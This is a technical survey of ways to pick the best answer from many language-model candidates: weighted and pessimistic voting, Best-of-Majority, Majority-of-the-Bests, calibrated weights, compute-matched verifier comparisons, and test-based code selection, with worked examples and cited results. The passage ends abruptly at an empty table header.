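In the eight-candidate example, the scores are 0.30, 0.35, 0.25 and 0.40 for the wrong answer A, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60 for the correct answer B, and 0.95 for the wrong answer C. Neither a majority vote nor best-of-N returns B. Each of the rules below can return B, but most do so only at some settings.

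### The weighted vote

The weighted vote adds up the scores of the candidates that give each answer and returns the answer with the largest total:

total(a) = sum of r_i over all candidates i with answer a.

A gets 1.30, B gets 2.10 and C gets 0.95, so the rule returns B. Each total equals the number of votes times the average score. B has one fewer vote than A, but its average score is 0.70, compared with 0.325 for A.

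Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) prove in *Inference Scaling Laws* that, as N grows, the weighted vote settles on the answer with the largest product of the model's probability of giving it and its average verifier score. In an earlier example, a model gave the correct answer 30% of the time and the leading wrong answer 40% of the time, so a plain vote over 400 candidates was almost always wrong. If the verifier's average score is 0.6 for the correct answer and 0.4 for the wrong one, the products are 0.18 and 0.16, so a large enough weighted vote is almost always right.

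The same scores can be more useful for weighting votes than for picking a single attempt. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) scores search agents' attempts by how well the retrieved documents support them. With eight attempts per question, a plain vote was right 67.3% of the time, the top-scoring attempt (best-of-N) 69.3% and the weighted vote 74.0%. A single wrong attempt can win best-of-N if it has the highest score, but a weighted vote can still choose the right answer if the attempts that agree on it have a higher combined score.

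The result of a weighted vote depends on the scores' zero point. Adding 10 to every score in the example gives A 41.3, B 32.1 and C 10.95, so A wins. Subtracting 1 instead gives −2.70, −0.90 and −0.05, so C wins. Reward models trained on the pairwise loss have a more or less arbitrary zero point, which may explain an odd result in *Majority of the Bests* (Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues, 2025). On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, a weighted vote scored 54.9%, while a plain vote over the same candidates scored 76.2%. If most of the scores were negative, an extra vote would usually have lowered an answer's total.

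### Pessimistic verification

An average of three scores is more reliable than a single score. Pessimistic verification, which Shi and Jin (2025) introduced in *Heimdall*, therefore ranks each answer by its average score minus a penalty for having few votes. Montgomery and colleagues use this version:

average score of a − α × ln N / (n_a + 1),

where n_a is the number of candidates with answer a, and α sets the strength of the penalty. With N = 8 and α = 0.5, the penalties are 0.21 for A, 0.26 for B and 0.52 for C. The results are 0.12, 0.44 and 0.43, so B wins narrowly. C wins if α is below about 0.48, and A wins if it is above about 3.6. At α = 0 the rule considers only the average scores, and at very high α it becomes a plain vote. Montgomery and colleagues found that 0.5 worked well, and both this rule and the weighted vote beat a plain vote in their tests.

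Shi and Jin designed the rule for a verifier that checks each candidate several times. Their verifier, Heimdall, is a language model trained to write out a check of a solution and then judge it right or wrong. They compare each answer to a slot machine that returns 1 or 0 on each play, and they prefer a machine with a good record over many plays to one with a perfect record over two. With M checks per candidate, the penalty becomes α × ln(NM) / (n_a × M + 1).

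In one experiment, researchers drew 256 candidates for each AIME 2025 problem from a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and checked each candidate 64 times, for a total of 16,384 checks per problem. Pessimistic verification solved 83.3% of the problems, compared with about 70% for a majority vote. At least one candidate was correct for 93.3% of the problems.

More checks also shrink the penalty. If C's score of 0.95 were the average of 64 checks, the penalty at Shi and Jin's setting of α = 0.1 would be only 0.01, and C would win. The rule protects against random variation in the verdicts, but if the verifier misjudges C in the same way every time, more checks will shrink the penalty without correcting the score. Heimdall's accuracy in judging AIME 2025 solutions levelled off at about 96%, and Shi and Jin attribute the remaining errors to biases that more checks can't remove.

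Grouping candidates by answer still helped when there were many checks. Shi and Jin compared their rule, pessimistic verification, with Zhao and colleagues' method of picking the single candidate with the best average verdict. With few checks per candidate, pessimistic verification had an advantage because of its penalty. The gap narrowed with many checks, but widened again when there were many candidates. Shi and Jin's explanation is that solutions with the same answer often take different routes to it, so a group's average depends less on how the verifier judges any one written solution.

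### Best-of-Majority

Best-of-Majority discards every answer whose share of the votes is below a threshold and returns the highest-scoring answer that remains:

return the answer with the highest score among those with n_a / N ≥ α.

Here α is a minimum vote share, not a penalty. A threshold of 20% removes C, which has 12.5% of the votes, and the rule returns B. A threshold of 40% also removes B and leaves only A. With a threshold of 12.5% or lower, C stays in and wins.

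Di, Ji and colleagues (2025) analyse this rule in *Best-of-Majority*. In their setting, a system draws N candidates and may submit k of them, and a problem counts as solved if any submission is correct. Returning one answer is the case k = 1. They measure regret, or how far the best submission falls short of the best possible answer.

They prove that voting can fail however many candidates the system draws, even if it weights the votes by perfectly accurate scores. Suppose the system gives the correct answer 20% of the time and a flawed answer 50% of the time, and the correct answer scores 1 while the flawed one deserves 0.5. Multiplying frequency by score gives 0.20 for the correct answer and 0.25 for the flawed one, so a weighted vote over many candidates returns the flawed answer. A verifier that scored every correct answer 1 and every wrong answer 0 would avoid this failure.

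With k submissions allowed, the earlier √N lower bound on best-of-N's worst-case regret becomes proportional to √(Nε²/k), up to a fixed ceiling, where ε² is again the verifier's mean squared error. Best-of-Majority's regret is at most proportional to √(Cε²/k), plus the verifier's error on the correct answer and a term that vanishes as N grows. C is one divided by the model's probability of giving the correct answer. This upper bound doesn't get worse as N grows, and no method can improve on it in the worst case by more than roughly a constant factor.

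The threshold works because, when a reward model's average error is small, only rare answers can have large errors. The earlier reward model, with a mean squared error of 0.01, could overrate a response by a full point only because that response made up 1% of candidates. If an answer makes up 5% of candidates, its score can be off by at most √(0.01/0.05), or about 0.45, for the same mean squared error.

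The theorem sets the threshold at three-quarters of the model's probability of giving the correct answer, but nobody knows that probability in advance, and a threshold that is too high removes the correct answer. Di and colleagues therefore tried several thresholds on the 500-problem subset of MATH, using 500 candidates per problem from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and a reward model trained for mathematics. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

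| Rule | One submission | Ten submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N (no threshold) | 83.6 | 90.0 |
| Threshold 0.3% | 86.0 | 90.0 |
| Threshold 0.5% | 86.8 | 90.2 |
| Threshold 1.5% | 87.4 | 89.8 |
| Majority vote | 86.4 | 90.0 |

The lowest threshold removes only answers that appeared once, since 0.3% of 500 candidates is 1.5. Removing those answers alone raised accuracy by 2.4 points with one submission. The advantage over a plain vote was at most one point, or five problems, and that was with the best of several thresholds tried on the same problems. With ten submissions, the choice of rule hardly mattered. On AIME problems, best-of-N tended to get worse as N rose from 100 to 2,000, while Best-of-Majority held steady, as the theory predicts.

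### Majority-of-the-Bests

Majority-of-the-Bests starts from the fact that best-of-N's answer depends on which candidates happen to be drawn. Rakhsha and colleagues describe a question on which a single candidate from a small Qwen model is right 30% of the time and best-of-N is right less than 80% of the time at any N. Running best-of-N on many separate pools and taking a vote over the winners would almost always give the right answer to this question, but it would require far too many candidates.

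One way to combine votes with verifier scores uses a statistical technique called bootstrapping. The program draws m candidates at random from the existing pool, putting each one back before the next draw, and records the answer of the candidate with the highest verifier score. It repeats this many times and returns the answer it recorded most often.

A formula can replace the repeated draws. With the candidates sorted from the lowest score to the highest, the one in position k wins a resample with probability

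(k/N)^m − ((k − 1)/N)^m,

because every draw must come from the lowest k candidates, but not every draw from the lowest k − 1. In the example, A's candidates fill the lowest four positions, B's the next three and C's the top one. A therefore wins with probability (4/8)^m, B with (7/8)^m − (4/8)^m and C with 1 − (7/8)^m.

| Resample size m | A wins | B wins | C wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 38% | 12% |
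| 2 | 25% | 52% | 23% |
| 4 | 6% | 52% | 41% |
| 5 | 3% | 48% | 49% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 34% | 66% |

With resamples of size 1, the rule is a plain vote and returns A. It returns B with size 2 and C with size 8. When the resample size m equals the number of sampled outputs N, the highest-scoring output appears in at least 63% of resamples and wins every one it appears in, so the rule always returns the same answer as best-of-N.

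The size m therefore has to be large enough for the scores to matter but small compared with the pool. Rakhsha and colleagues prove that the estimated shares approach the true ones if m grows with N while m/N shrinks to zero. The square root of N meets both conditions. For eight candidates, it rounds down to 2. The square root is the default in scorio, an open-source library that implements this rule and Best-of-Majority.

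They also give an adaptive method. It computes the winning shares for sizes N, 0.75N, 0.56N and so on, and picks the size at which the shares change least from one step to the next. Earlier work in statistics suggests that this change tracks the shares' error, which can't be measured directly. In their tests, both methods came close to the accuracy of the best size.

The tests of Majority-of-the-Bests covered three small models, two reward models and five question sets, making 30 combinations, with 128 candidates per question. The method beat best-of-N in 25 of them. On the MATH subset it won with all six pairs of model and reward model, by 2.5 to 11.4 points, but best-of-N was a weak baseline there, since a plain vote also beat it with five of the six pairs. The lead over a weighted vote was smaller, from 0 to 2.5 points. One benefit over the weighted vote is that Majority-of-the-Bests uses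 only the order of the scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change its answer.

Like a plain vote, Majority-of-the-Bests makes a likely answer nearly certain, whether it is right or wrong. Rakhsha and colleagues analyze this for a true-or-false question and a verifier that gives correct candidates 1 and wrong ones 0, plus a random error. Suppose the model is right 30% of the time and the error follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. With unlimited candidates, best-of-N is right 54% of the time and Majority-of-the-Bests is always right. With a mean error of 2, best-of-N is right 41% of the time and Majority-of-the-Bests is always wrong.

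### Fitting the weights to the model and the verifier

The weighted vote takes each score at face value, although a score of 0.6 from one verifier may be better evidence than 0.8 from another. Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2026) derive the best weights in *Optimal Aggregation of LLM and PRM Signals for Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR. They assume that the candidates and their scores are independent once the correct answer is known, and that no answer is more likely than another beforehand. A candidate with score r then has the weight

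log(P(r | correct) / P(r | wrong)) + log(q(m − 1) / (1 − q)),

where q is the model's accuracy on the question and m is now the number of different answers. The first term compares how often correct and wrong candidates get that score. The second gives every vote more weight when the model is more reliable.

Weights can be negative. Suppose a score of 0.3 is three times as common among wrong candidates as among correct ones, so the first term is −1.1. If the model is right 40% of the time and there are three possible answers, the second term is 0.3 and the weight is −0.8. Four candidates with this score and the same answer lower that answer's total by 3.2, because four correct candidates would be unlikely to all get a score more typical of wrong ones. In an ordinary weighted vote, each would add 0.3 to the total.

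Nobody knows these quantities for a new question, so Kuang and colleagues fit simpler weights on problems with known answers. The linear version weights each candidate by r − b, so a candidate scoring below the cutoff b counts against its answer. With b = 0.5, the totals in the example are −0.70 for A, 0.60 for B and 0.45 for C, so B wins. The logit version uses the weight log(r/(1 − r)) − log(b/(1 − b)), which exaggerates differences between scores near 0 and 1. It selects C at b = 0.5 but B at b = 0.4.

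For each pair of generator and verifier, a program tries a range of cutoffs and keeps the one that gives correct answers to the most calibration problems. Kuang and colleagues used 1,000 such problems from MATH, or 100 when testing on the smaller subset. For the linear version, they searched cutoffs from −1 to 1. The best cutoff was above zero for every generator, so low scores always counted against an answer.

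The experiments used five generators with seven process reward models. The table shows, for four of the reward models, the percentage of MATH problems solved with 32 candidates, averaged over the generators. The last column uses the true answers to set the weights for each question, so it is an upper bound and not a usable method.

| Process reward model | Majority vote | Best-of-N | Weighted vote | Logit weights | Weights from true answers |
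|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-PRM800K | 57.1 | 52.7 | 57.4 | 57.6 | 61.7 |
| Llama3.1-8B-PRM-Mistral | 57.1 | 58.3 | 59.4 | 62.6 | 65.3 |
| Llama3.1-8B-PRM-DeepSeek | 57.1 | 58.9 | 59.7 | 61.5 | 65.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 57.1 | 61.8 | 60.8 | 63.3 | 66.5 |

With the weakest verifier, every form of weighting scored within half a point of a plain vote. With the strongest, the ordinary weighted vote did worse than best-of-N because it gave too much influence to answers with many low-scoring votes. Fitting the cutoff removed that disadvantage. On average over all 35 pairs, logit weights matched the accuracy of the ordinary weighted vote with 37% of the computation on MATH and 21% on the subset.

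Kuang and colleagues got worse results when they followed the formula more closely by estimating the score distributions and the model's accuracy on each question. With most reward models, the accuracy estimate was off by more than 20 points on average, and the distributions varied a lot between questions.

Gains outside mathematics were smaller. On MMLU-Pro subjects with 16 candidates, logit weights scored 58.8% and the ordinary weighted vote 57.7%. When the calibration problems came from a different subject than the test questions, the scores were 58.2% and 57.6%.

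The independence assumption is the rule's weak point. If a verifier underrates an unusual but valid method, it may give low scores to ten correct candidates that use it, and the rule will count that one mistake ten times. The rule can also fail if the cutoff is set too high. When every candidate scores below the cutoff, each vote counts against its answer, and the answer with the fewest votes tends to win. In the example, a linear cutoff of 1 returns C.

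### The cost to lone correct answers

All these rules penalize rare answers, which protects against a single candidate that the verifier scored too high but can also reject a correct answer. In the earlier AIME problem, only one of 200 candidates gave the correct answer, 601, and best-of-N selected it.

An ordinary weighted vote would return the most common answer, "1", if its 124 candidates averaged a score above 0.008. Pessimistic verification with α = 0.5 would reduce the score of the correct answer, 601, from 0.98 to −0.34, but would subtract only 0.02 from the score of "1". Best-of-Majority would discard 601 at any threshold above 0.5%. For Majority-of-the-Bests, the square-root rule gives resamples of 14 candidates, and only 7% of these resamples would include the correct one.

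Rakhsha and colleagues likewise found that reducing the number of candidates from N to m hurt performance most on questions where the reward model was accurate but the generator was rarely right. Best-of-N is therefore the better choice for a system with a dependable check, such as a proof checker, while the hybrids suit verifiers that are informative but sometimes badly wrong.

Weaker penalties make it easier to select a correct answer that appears only once, but the verifier still has to score that answer highly. In four of Shi and Jin's AIME 2025 problems, only one of the 256 candidates was correct. Their rule, which had almost no penalty after 64 checks per candidate, selected the correct candidate in one of the four. The other three problems involved spatial reasoning, which Shi and Jin describe as a weakness of the model they trained as the verifier.

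*Compare to Correct* (2026) adjusts each answer's share of the votes according to pairwise comparisons between answers, with a penalty for moving far from the original shares. The comparisons can easily reverse a four-to-three vote, but they must favor the minority answer much more strongly to reverse a large majority.

### Uninformative scores and shared misconceptions

If a verifier gives every answer the same average score, the weighted vote ranks answers by number of votes, as a plain vote does. Majority-of-the-Bests also behaves like a vote in that case. Uninformative scores therefore do less harm to these hybrids than to best-of-N, which then picks a candidate more or less at random, but the computation used for scoring is wasted.

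Weighting votes by an older verifier's scores can make little difference with strong reasoning models. *Hidden States as Early Signals* compares a plain vote with one weighted by Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, using 64 candidates from each of two reasoning models. The weights changed accuracy by −0.7 to +2.5 points across AIME, HMMT and GPQA-Diamond.

A verifier does more damage when it favours the leading wrong answer. A reward model that scores correct solutions higher on average doesn't guarantee that the weighted vote has a higher limit than the plain vote, although Wu and colleagues remark that it does. Suppose the correct answer has a 40% share and an average score of 0.5, the leading wrong answer has 35% and 0.6, and scattered wrong answers make up the other 25% and average 0.1. Wrong candidates average 0.39 overall, so this example meets the condition. But multiplying share by score gives 0.20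 for the correct answer and 0.21 for the leading wrong one, so the weighted vote picks the wrong answer when the plain vote would have been correct.

If the majority answer is wrong and the verifier makes the same mistake, its scores reinforce the vote, and the wrong answer appears to have support from two sources. Suppose the verifier in the eight-candidate example gave each of A's candidates 0.8 and each of B's 0.5, and left C at 0.95. The weighted vote would then favour A over B by 3.2 to 1.5. Pessimistic verification, Best-of-Majority with a 20% threshold and Majority-of-the-Bests with resamples of 2 would also return A.

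This is a particular risk when a model judges its own candidates. *Verification Mirage* (2026) collected wrong answers to medical image questions from six models and had each model judge them, without revealing which model wrote each answer. The models were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than other models', even after the analysis adjusted for some models being more lenient and some errors being more convincing.

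*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) tested twelve models as both solvers and verifiers and found that verifiers accepted wrong answers more often when the solver's solutions were similar to their own. Strong reasoning models gained least from checking their own work and most from a verifier in another model family. The study also found that a verifier's overall accuracy doesn't reliably predict how much it will improve a solver's results. A more direct test of a verifier for weighted voting is to take problems with known answers that the plain vote gets wrong, and compare the verifier's average score for the correct answer with its average score for the leading wrong one.

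## Results on mathematics at equal compute

Most of the comparisons so far gave every method the same candidates, so they show how well each method selects but not how much computation the selection takes. Voting takes almost none once the candidates exist, while a verifier that writes out its reasoning can use as much as generating another solution. Someone with enough compute for 16 candidates and a written check of each could instead generate 32 or more candidates and take a vote, so it is fairer to compare the verifier with that larger vote.

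Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, express the cost in a formula. If the same model writes solutions and checks, and a check takes λ times as many tokens as a solution, then S solutions with V checks each cost as much as

S(1 + λV)

unchecked solutions. With λ = 2 and 32 checks per candidate, eight checked candidates cost as much as a vote over 520. In one of their tests, a small Llama model with 32 checks per candidate matched a vote that used four times as many candidates. At equal N the verifier looks four times as efficient, but by the formula it used about 16 times as much computation.

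*Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) compared seven prompting methods with majority votes that used the same total number of generated tokens. The tests used Qwen models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on GSM8K and MATH. No method reliably beat the vote in any of the 36 comparisons, and in ten of them the method did reliably worse. One method had the model pick the best of its own eight candidates. With the smallest model, a majority vote over the same eight candidates scored 8.0 points higher on GSM8K and 11.3 points higher on MATH. With the largest model, the vote led by 2.0 and 1.3 points, which is within the margin of error.

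### A small scorer on four benchmarks

Scoring an answer with a trained reward model takes much less compute than generating a written check. Montgomery and colleagues tested their 1.5-billion-parameter verifier on candidates from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. They drew 128 candidates for each AIME problem and 64 for each problem in GPQA and LiveBench Math, a set of mathematics questions designed to limit overlap with training data. The table gives the percentage of problems solved with 32 candidates, averaged over 1,000 random draws from these pools.

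| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveBench Math | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single candidate | 67.0 | 51.9 | 62.1 | 56.9 |
| Majority vote | 83.4 | 66.6 | 67.0 | 63.5 |
| Best-of-N | 79.1 | 60.8 | 64.1 | 63.9 |
| Weighted vote | 85.6 | 68.8 | 67.5 | 65.0 |
| Pessimistic verification | 85.5 | 69.1 | 67.8 | 65.6 |

Best-of-N, which selects the output with the highest verifier score, did worse than majority vote on all three mathematics benchmarks, by up to 5.8 points. Using the same scores to adjust the vote gave better results than the unadjusted vote on all four benchmarks.

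The better hybrid beat the vote by 0.8 to 2.5 points. The paper's margins of error are at most 0.6 points, but they cover only random variation in which candidates were drawn, and a different set of problems could change the results much more. On AIME 2025, a lead of 2.5 points is less than one problem out of thirty. The consistency of the lead is better evidence than its size. The lead held for generators with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and, on AIME 2024, for 2 to 128 candidates. With four candidates, the hybrids solved 79.7% of the AIME 2024 problems, 3.7 points more than the vote.

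Generating 32 candidates for an AIME 2025 problem took about 2.0 × 10^16 arithmetic operations, and scoring them added 2.0%. The verifier is about a twentieth of the generator's size and processes each solution in one pass. Its input leaves out the generator's private reasoning, because Montgomery and colleagues found that including it made the verifier's choices worse. Generating one more candidate would take more compute than scoring all 32, so with a verifier this small, comparing methods at an equal number of candidates is nearly the same as comparing them at equal compute.

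### When written checks start to win

Montgomery and colleagues also tested Heimdall, the 32-billion-parameter verifier that writes out its checks. Checking each of the 32 candidates once took 3.1 × 10^16 operations, about one and a half times as many as generating them. The compute for generating and checking them would be enough for a majority vote over roughly 80 candidates. On one H100 processor, generating the candidates took 24 minutes and scoring them took 1.7 seconds, while checking each one twice with Heimdall took 57 minutes.

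With one check per candidate, Heimdall never matched the hybrids that used the small scorer, even at 128 candidates. Two checks per candidate worked best, and with them Heimdall began to outperform the hybrids at about 2.2 × 10^16 operations per problem, or 22.5 minutes. That is enough compute for about 35 unchecked candidates, or eight or nine with two checks each.

Below that point, Heimdall does worse mainly because it has too few candidates. The small scorer's largest reported lead, 15.3 points, came at a budget of 13.8 minutes. By the paper's timings, that budget allows about 16 scored candidates, but only two candidates with two written checks each. At 15.7 minutes, which allows four checked candidates, the lead fell to 2.8 points.

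With a very large amount of computation, written checks can be much more accurate than a vote. In Shi and Jin's experiment on AIME 2025, Heimdall beat the vote by about 13 points. It checked each of 256 candidates 64 times, which took about as much computation as writing 25,000 candidates, if each check took as much as Montgomery and colleagues measured. A vote over that many candidates would probably have been little more accurate, because a vote's accuracy levels off as candidates are added.

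Singhi and colleagues found the same pattern when one model both solved the problems and checked the solutions. They used best-of-N, scoring each candidate by its average verdict. In the table, compute is a multiple of what the majority vote needed to reach its best accuracy.

| Model and benchmark | Compute to match the vote | Compute for the gain | Gain over the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained to verify, MATH | 8× | 128× | 3.8% |
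| Qwen-2.5-7B, trained to verify, MATH | 64× | 512× | 5.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted, MATH | 4× | 64× | 1.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted, GPQA-Diamond | – | 256× | 2.5% |
| QwQ-32B, prompted, AIME 2025 | 4× | 16× | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained to verify, AIME 2024 | 16× | 256× | Nearly double |

According to the paper's summary, the verifier needs up to eight times as much compute to match the vote, but with the Qwen model it needed 64 times as much. Most of the gains are small in absolute terms. A 2.5% gain is fewer than two problems on either GPQA-Diamond, with 64 questions, or AIME, with 30. The gains were larger on harder problems. On the hardest level of MATH, the trained Llama verifier solved up to 30% more problems than the vote.

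Written checks start to beat majority vote at very different budgets in the two studies. The small Llama model's vote levelled off at about 128 candidates, and checks started to win at eight times that budget, or roughly 1,000 candidates, compared with 35 for Heimdall. One likely reason is the quality of the checks. Singhi and colleagues usually needed at least 32 checks per candidate, which suggests that single verdicts were noisy, while Heimdall did best with two. In Singhi and colleagues' study, a trained verifier also needed up to 16 times less compute than a prompted one to reach the same accuracy. Another likely reason is that Montgomery and colleagues combined Heimdall's verdicts with the vote counts, while Singhi and colleagues ignored the counts.

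### Checking fewer steps

Written checks take even more compute when a verifier writes one for every reasoning step, because the compute then grows with the length of the candidates as well as their number. *GICA*, by Amiri, V and colleagues, reduces this compute by treating selection as a bandit problem, in which a program uses the results so far to decide what to test next. The method treats each candidate as a combination of steps, applies the result of each check to related steps, and continues until it can identify the best few candidates with a chosen level of confidence.

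On three mathematics benchmarks, GICA was as accurate as checking every step, and it used 4.6 times fewer verifier calls and 4.5 times less running time than competing bandit methods. A majority vote still takes much less compute than GICA. In the earlier example with 32 checks and λ = 2, a 4.6-fold cut in checking would reduce the compute needed for one checked candidate from that of 65 unchecked candidates to that of about 15.

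### The best method changes with budget and model

The best use of a small budget also depends on how a model reasons. Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, tested methods that need no verifier on AIME and GPQA-Diamond with eight open models. One method was the majority vote, and another ran several candidates in parallel and returned the first to finish, which is the shortest. They also tried beam search, which extends several high-probability partial solutions at once, but widening the search left accuracy flat or lowered it.

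For a large compute budget, they recommend a majority vote over many candidates for every type of model. For a small budget, they recommend taking the first candidate to finish if the model's shorter solutions are more often right, as with DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. If the model benefits from longer reasoning on hard problems, as Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-120B do, they recommend a single ordinary output at that budget.

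The selection method can greatly affect accuracy. A vote over eight candidates solved 80% of the AIME 2025 problems with both QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B. Taking the first candidate to finish solved 70% with QwQ-32B but only 40% with Qwen3-32B.

The savings from stopping early are probably smaller than the paper's token counts suggest. For QwQ-32B, the paper lists an average of 106,000 tokens for the vote and 10,400 for the first candidate to finish. But the winning candidate averaged about 9,600 tokens, and the other seven had been running for just as long. Together, the eight would have written about 77,000 tokens, so stopping early would save roughly a quarter of the vote's tokens, not the 90% implied by the listed counts. The rule shortens the wait for an answer, but a user with very little computation available should draw one candidate.

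### Harder contests and stronger models

On very hard problems, voting still leaves correct answers unselected. *Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) reports results from the third AI Mathematical Olympiad competition, which had 50 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. Each entry had five hours on one H100 processor to attempt them all. GPT-OSS-120B with a vote over eight candidates solved 39.3 problems on average over 21 runs. Its coverage was about 45.5 problems with 20 candidates and about 49 with 100, according to the organisers' data.

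Nitarach attributes the gap to selection and suggests a verifier, but didn't test one. Some of the gap exists only because a set of 20 candidates sometimes includes a correct answer when a set of eight doesn't. Ma and Zhang also found, on recent contest problems, that most wrong votes occurred when none of the candidates was correct.

Under the competition's fixed time limit, sampling more candidates also left less time for each one. Raising the number of candidates from 8 to 32 reduced the smaller GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on a single candidate from 61% to 52%, which lowered its score from 31 to 26. The exact size of this last drop is uncertain, since scores from three runs with eight candidates ranged from 28 to 35.

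*When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues, 2026) directly compares verification with voting at equal compute. Its system rewrites a solution as separate steps, has language models judge each one, and either certifies the answer or declines to give one. On 100 GPQA-Diamond questions, it certified an answer in 35% of attempts, and 87.6% of those answers were right. It wrote about as many tokens per question as eight or nine ordinary candidates, so the paper compares it with a vote over eight candidates that answered only when enough of them agreed. This vote also answered 35% of the questions, and 82.9% of its answers were right. The difference of 4.8 points has a 95% interval from −8.2 to 18.5, so it doesn't show which method is better. A vote over 30 candidates answered 41% of the questions and was right on 92.7% of them, using 1.57 times as many tokens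 in total as the verifier.

On 100 easy problems from the MATH subset, a single solution was right 93–97% of the time. Certification raised accuracy among answered problems by at most 4.8 points, and the system declined 13–27% of attempts. But on AIME 2025, where a first solution was right 49% of the time, 94.7% of certified answers were correct. The system certified only 19 of 90 attempts there, mostly because 69 ended in software errors.

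In other tests, too, selection methods were hard to tell apart when scores were near the maximum. Liu's panel of different models did no better than simpler methods on GSM8K, where coverage was 97.9%. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) compares voting rules on 15 combinations of model and dataset. When the number of candidates varied by question, a vote weighted by the model's certainty was best in all nine combinations with Qwen models or a small Gemma model. With GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma4-26B, which reached about 97% on AIME 2025, the best rule depended on the dataset.

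Strong models may also gain less from checking their own work because they already check it while solving problems. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* reports that phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of outputs from Qwen3 models, 73% from DeepSeek's reasoning models, and 1–2% from older Llama and Qwen models.

The evidence that the hybrid beats majority vote, and that majority vote beats best-of-N, is therefore strongest for models that solve about half to two-thirds of the problems with one candidate. None of these newer tests shows the ranking reversing for stronger models, but the differences become too small for a 30-problem test to detect.

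### Dividing a budget

When the compute budget covers at most about eight candidates, nearly all of it should go to generating them. Majority vote is the default way to choose among them. If a small trained scorer exists for that kind of problem, it is worth adding because it helps even with two to four candidates and uses almost no compute. Each candidate should have enough time to finish, even if that means sampling fewer.

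With a medium budget, enough for about eight to a few dozen candidates, almost all the computation should still go to generating candidates, and a hybrid rule should combine votes and scores. Drawing fewer candidates on easy problems saves computation. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, a rule that varied the number of candidates solved 79.5% of problems, while always drawing 256 candidates solved 79.7% but used more than five times as many tokens. Written checks become competitive towards the top of this budget range, but only if the verifier is as good as Heimdall.

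With a large budget, when more candidates no longer improve the vote, written checks are the better use of additional computation. For the small Llama model on MATH, Singhi and colleagues estimated that the number of candidates should grow as the budget to the power 0.57, and the number of checks per candidate as the budget to the power 0.39. With ten times the budget, this means about 3.7 times as many candidates and 2.5 times as many checks of each. For the two other models they tested, the best split leaned even more strongly towards candidates.

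It makes sense to try a stronger model before using many times more compute to gain a few points. In Nitarach's tests with eight candidates, switching from GPT-OSS-20B to GPT-OSS-120B raised the average score from 31.0 to 39.3. The larger model needs more memory but activates only about 40% more parameters per token.

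## Choosing among programs and code patches

Programs rarely match as text, but two correct ones should produce the same output from the same input. So a system can run every candidate on the same inputs, group the candidates whose outputs all match, and return one from the largest group. This is a majority vote that compares lists of outputs instead of final answers.

Menet, Hersche and colleagues note in *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (2026) that a language model splits its probability among the many ways of writing one algorithm, much as votes can split between spellings of one number. Grouping programs that produce the same output adds their probabilities back together.

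This vote needs inputs but not their correct outputs. A test contains both, so it can reject a wrong program even when most candidates produce the same wrong output. But a test with a wrong expected output also rejects correct programs.

### Supplied tests, written tests and CodeT

Some tasks come with tests, such as the worked examples in a contest problem. For these tasks, Galanti, Susskind and Malach (2026), in *Fewer Bits, More Tries*, run each candidate on the supplied tests and return the passing program with the highest average token log-probability. If no program passes, they choose from all the candidates by the same measure.

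When a task has no tests, the model can write some, and the system can return the program that passes the most. But the model may get an expected output wrong, perhaps through the same misconception that spoiled some of its programs. CodeT, a method from 2022, allows for this by scoring groups of programs together with the tests they pass:

1. The model writes candidate programs and, separately, tests.
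2. The system runs every program on every test.
3. It groups the programs that pass exactly the same tests.
4. It multiplies the number of programs in each group by the number of tests they pass.
5. It returns a program from the group with the highest product.

Suppose a program must return the number of days in February of a given year. Years divisible by 4 are leap years, except century years not divisible by 400, so February 1900 had 28 days. The model writes five programs. A, B and C apply the full rule, D checks only whether the year is divisible by 4, and E always returns 28. The model also writes three tests, and the third makes the same mistake as D.

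| Test | A, B and C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 has 28 days | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 2024 has 29 days | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| 1900 has 29 days (wrong) | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Tests passed | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| CodeT score | 3 × 2 = 6 | 1 × 3 = 3 | 1 × 1 = 1 |

Choosing the program that passes the most tests returns D, which is wrong. CodeT returns a correct program because three programs all pass the first two tests. A vote on outputs alone, which doesn't use the expected values, also returns a correct program because three programs output 28, 29 and 28.

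CodeT fails if the misconception is common enough. If E had also checked only for divisibility by 4, the two groups would have tied at 6. If C had made that mistake as well, the wrong group would have won by 9 to 4. The choice of inputs matters too. Without a test for a century year, A, B, C and D would have behaved identically, and the system might have returned D.

### Finding inputs that separate programs

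Software can search for inputs that distinguish candidate programs without calling the model. *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (Cho, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses symbolic execution, which treats the input as an unknown and works out the conditions under which a program takes each path through its code. A solver then looks for an input that makes two programs behave differently.

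The method first discards any candidate that fails the examples in the problem statement. It then compares each remaining program with one representative of each group, starting with the largest group. The program joins the group if the solver finds no valid input on which the two differ within a time limit. Otherwise, the method tries the next group, and it starts a new group if none matches. It returns the representative of the largest group.

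In one problem about choosing numbers with the largest product, all ten candidate programs passed the examples. The solver then found that the first two programs returned 0 and 1 for the list 0, 0, −1. The method ended with four groups, and all seven programs in the largest group were correct.

The table gives the percentage of problems solved with ten candidates, averaged over seven models. HumanEval+ is a set of 164 short Python tasks, and the LiveCodeBench problems come from programming contests.

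| Method | HumanEval+ | LiveCodeBench |
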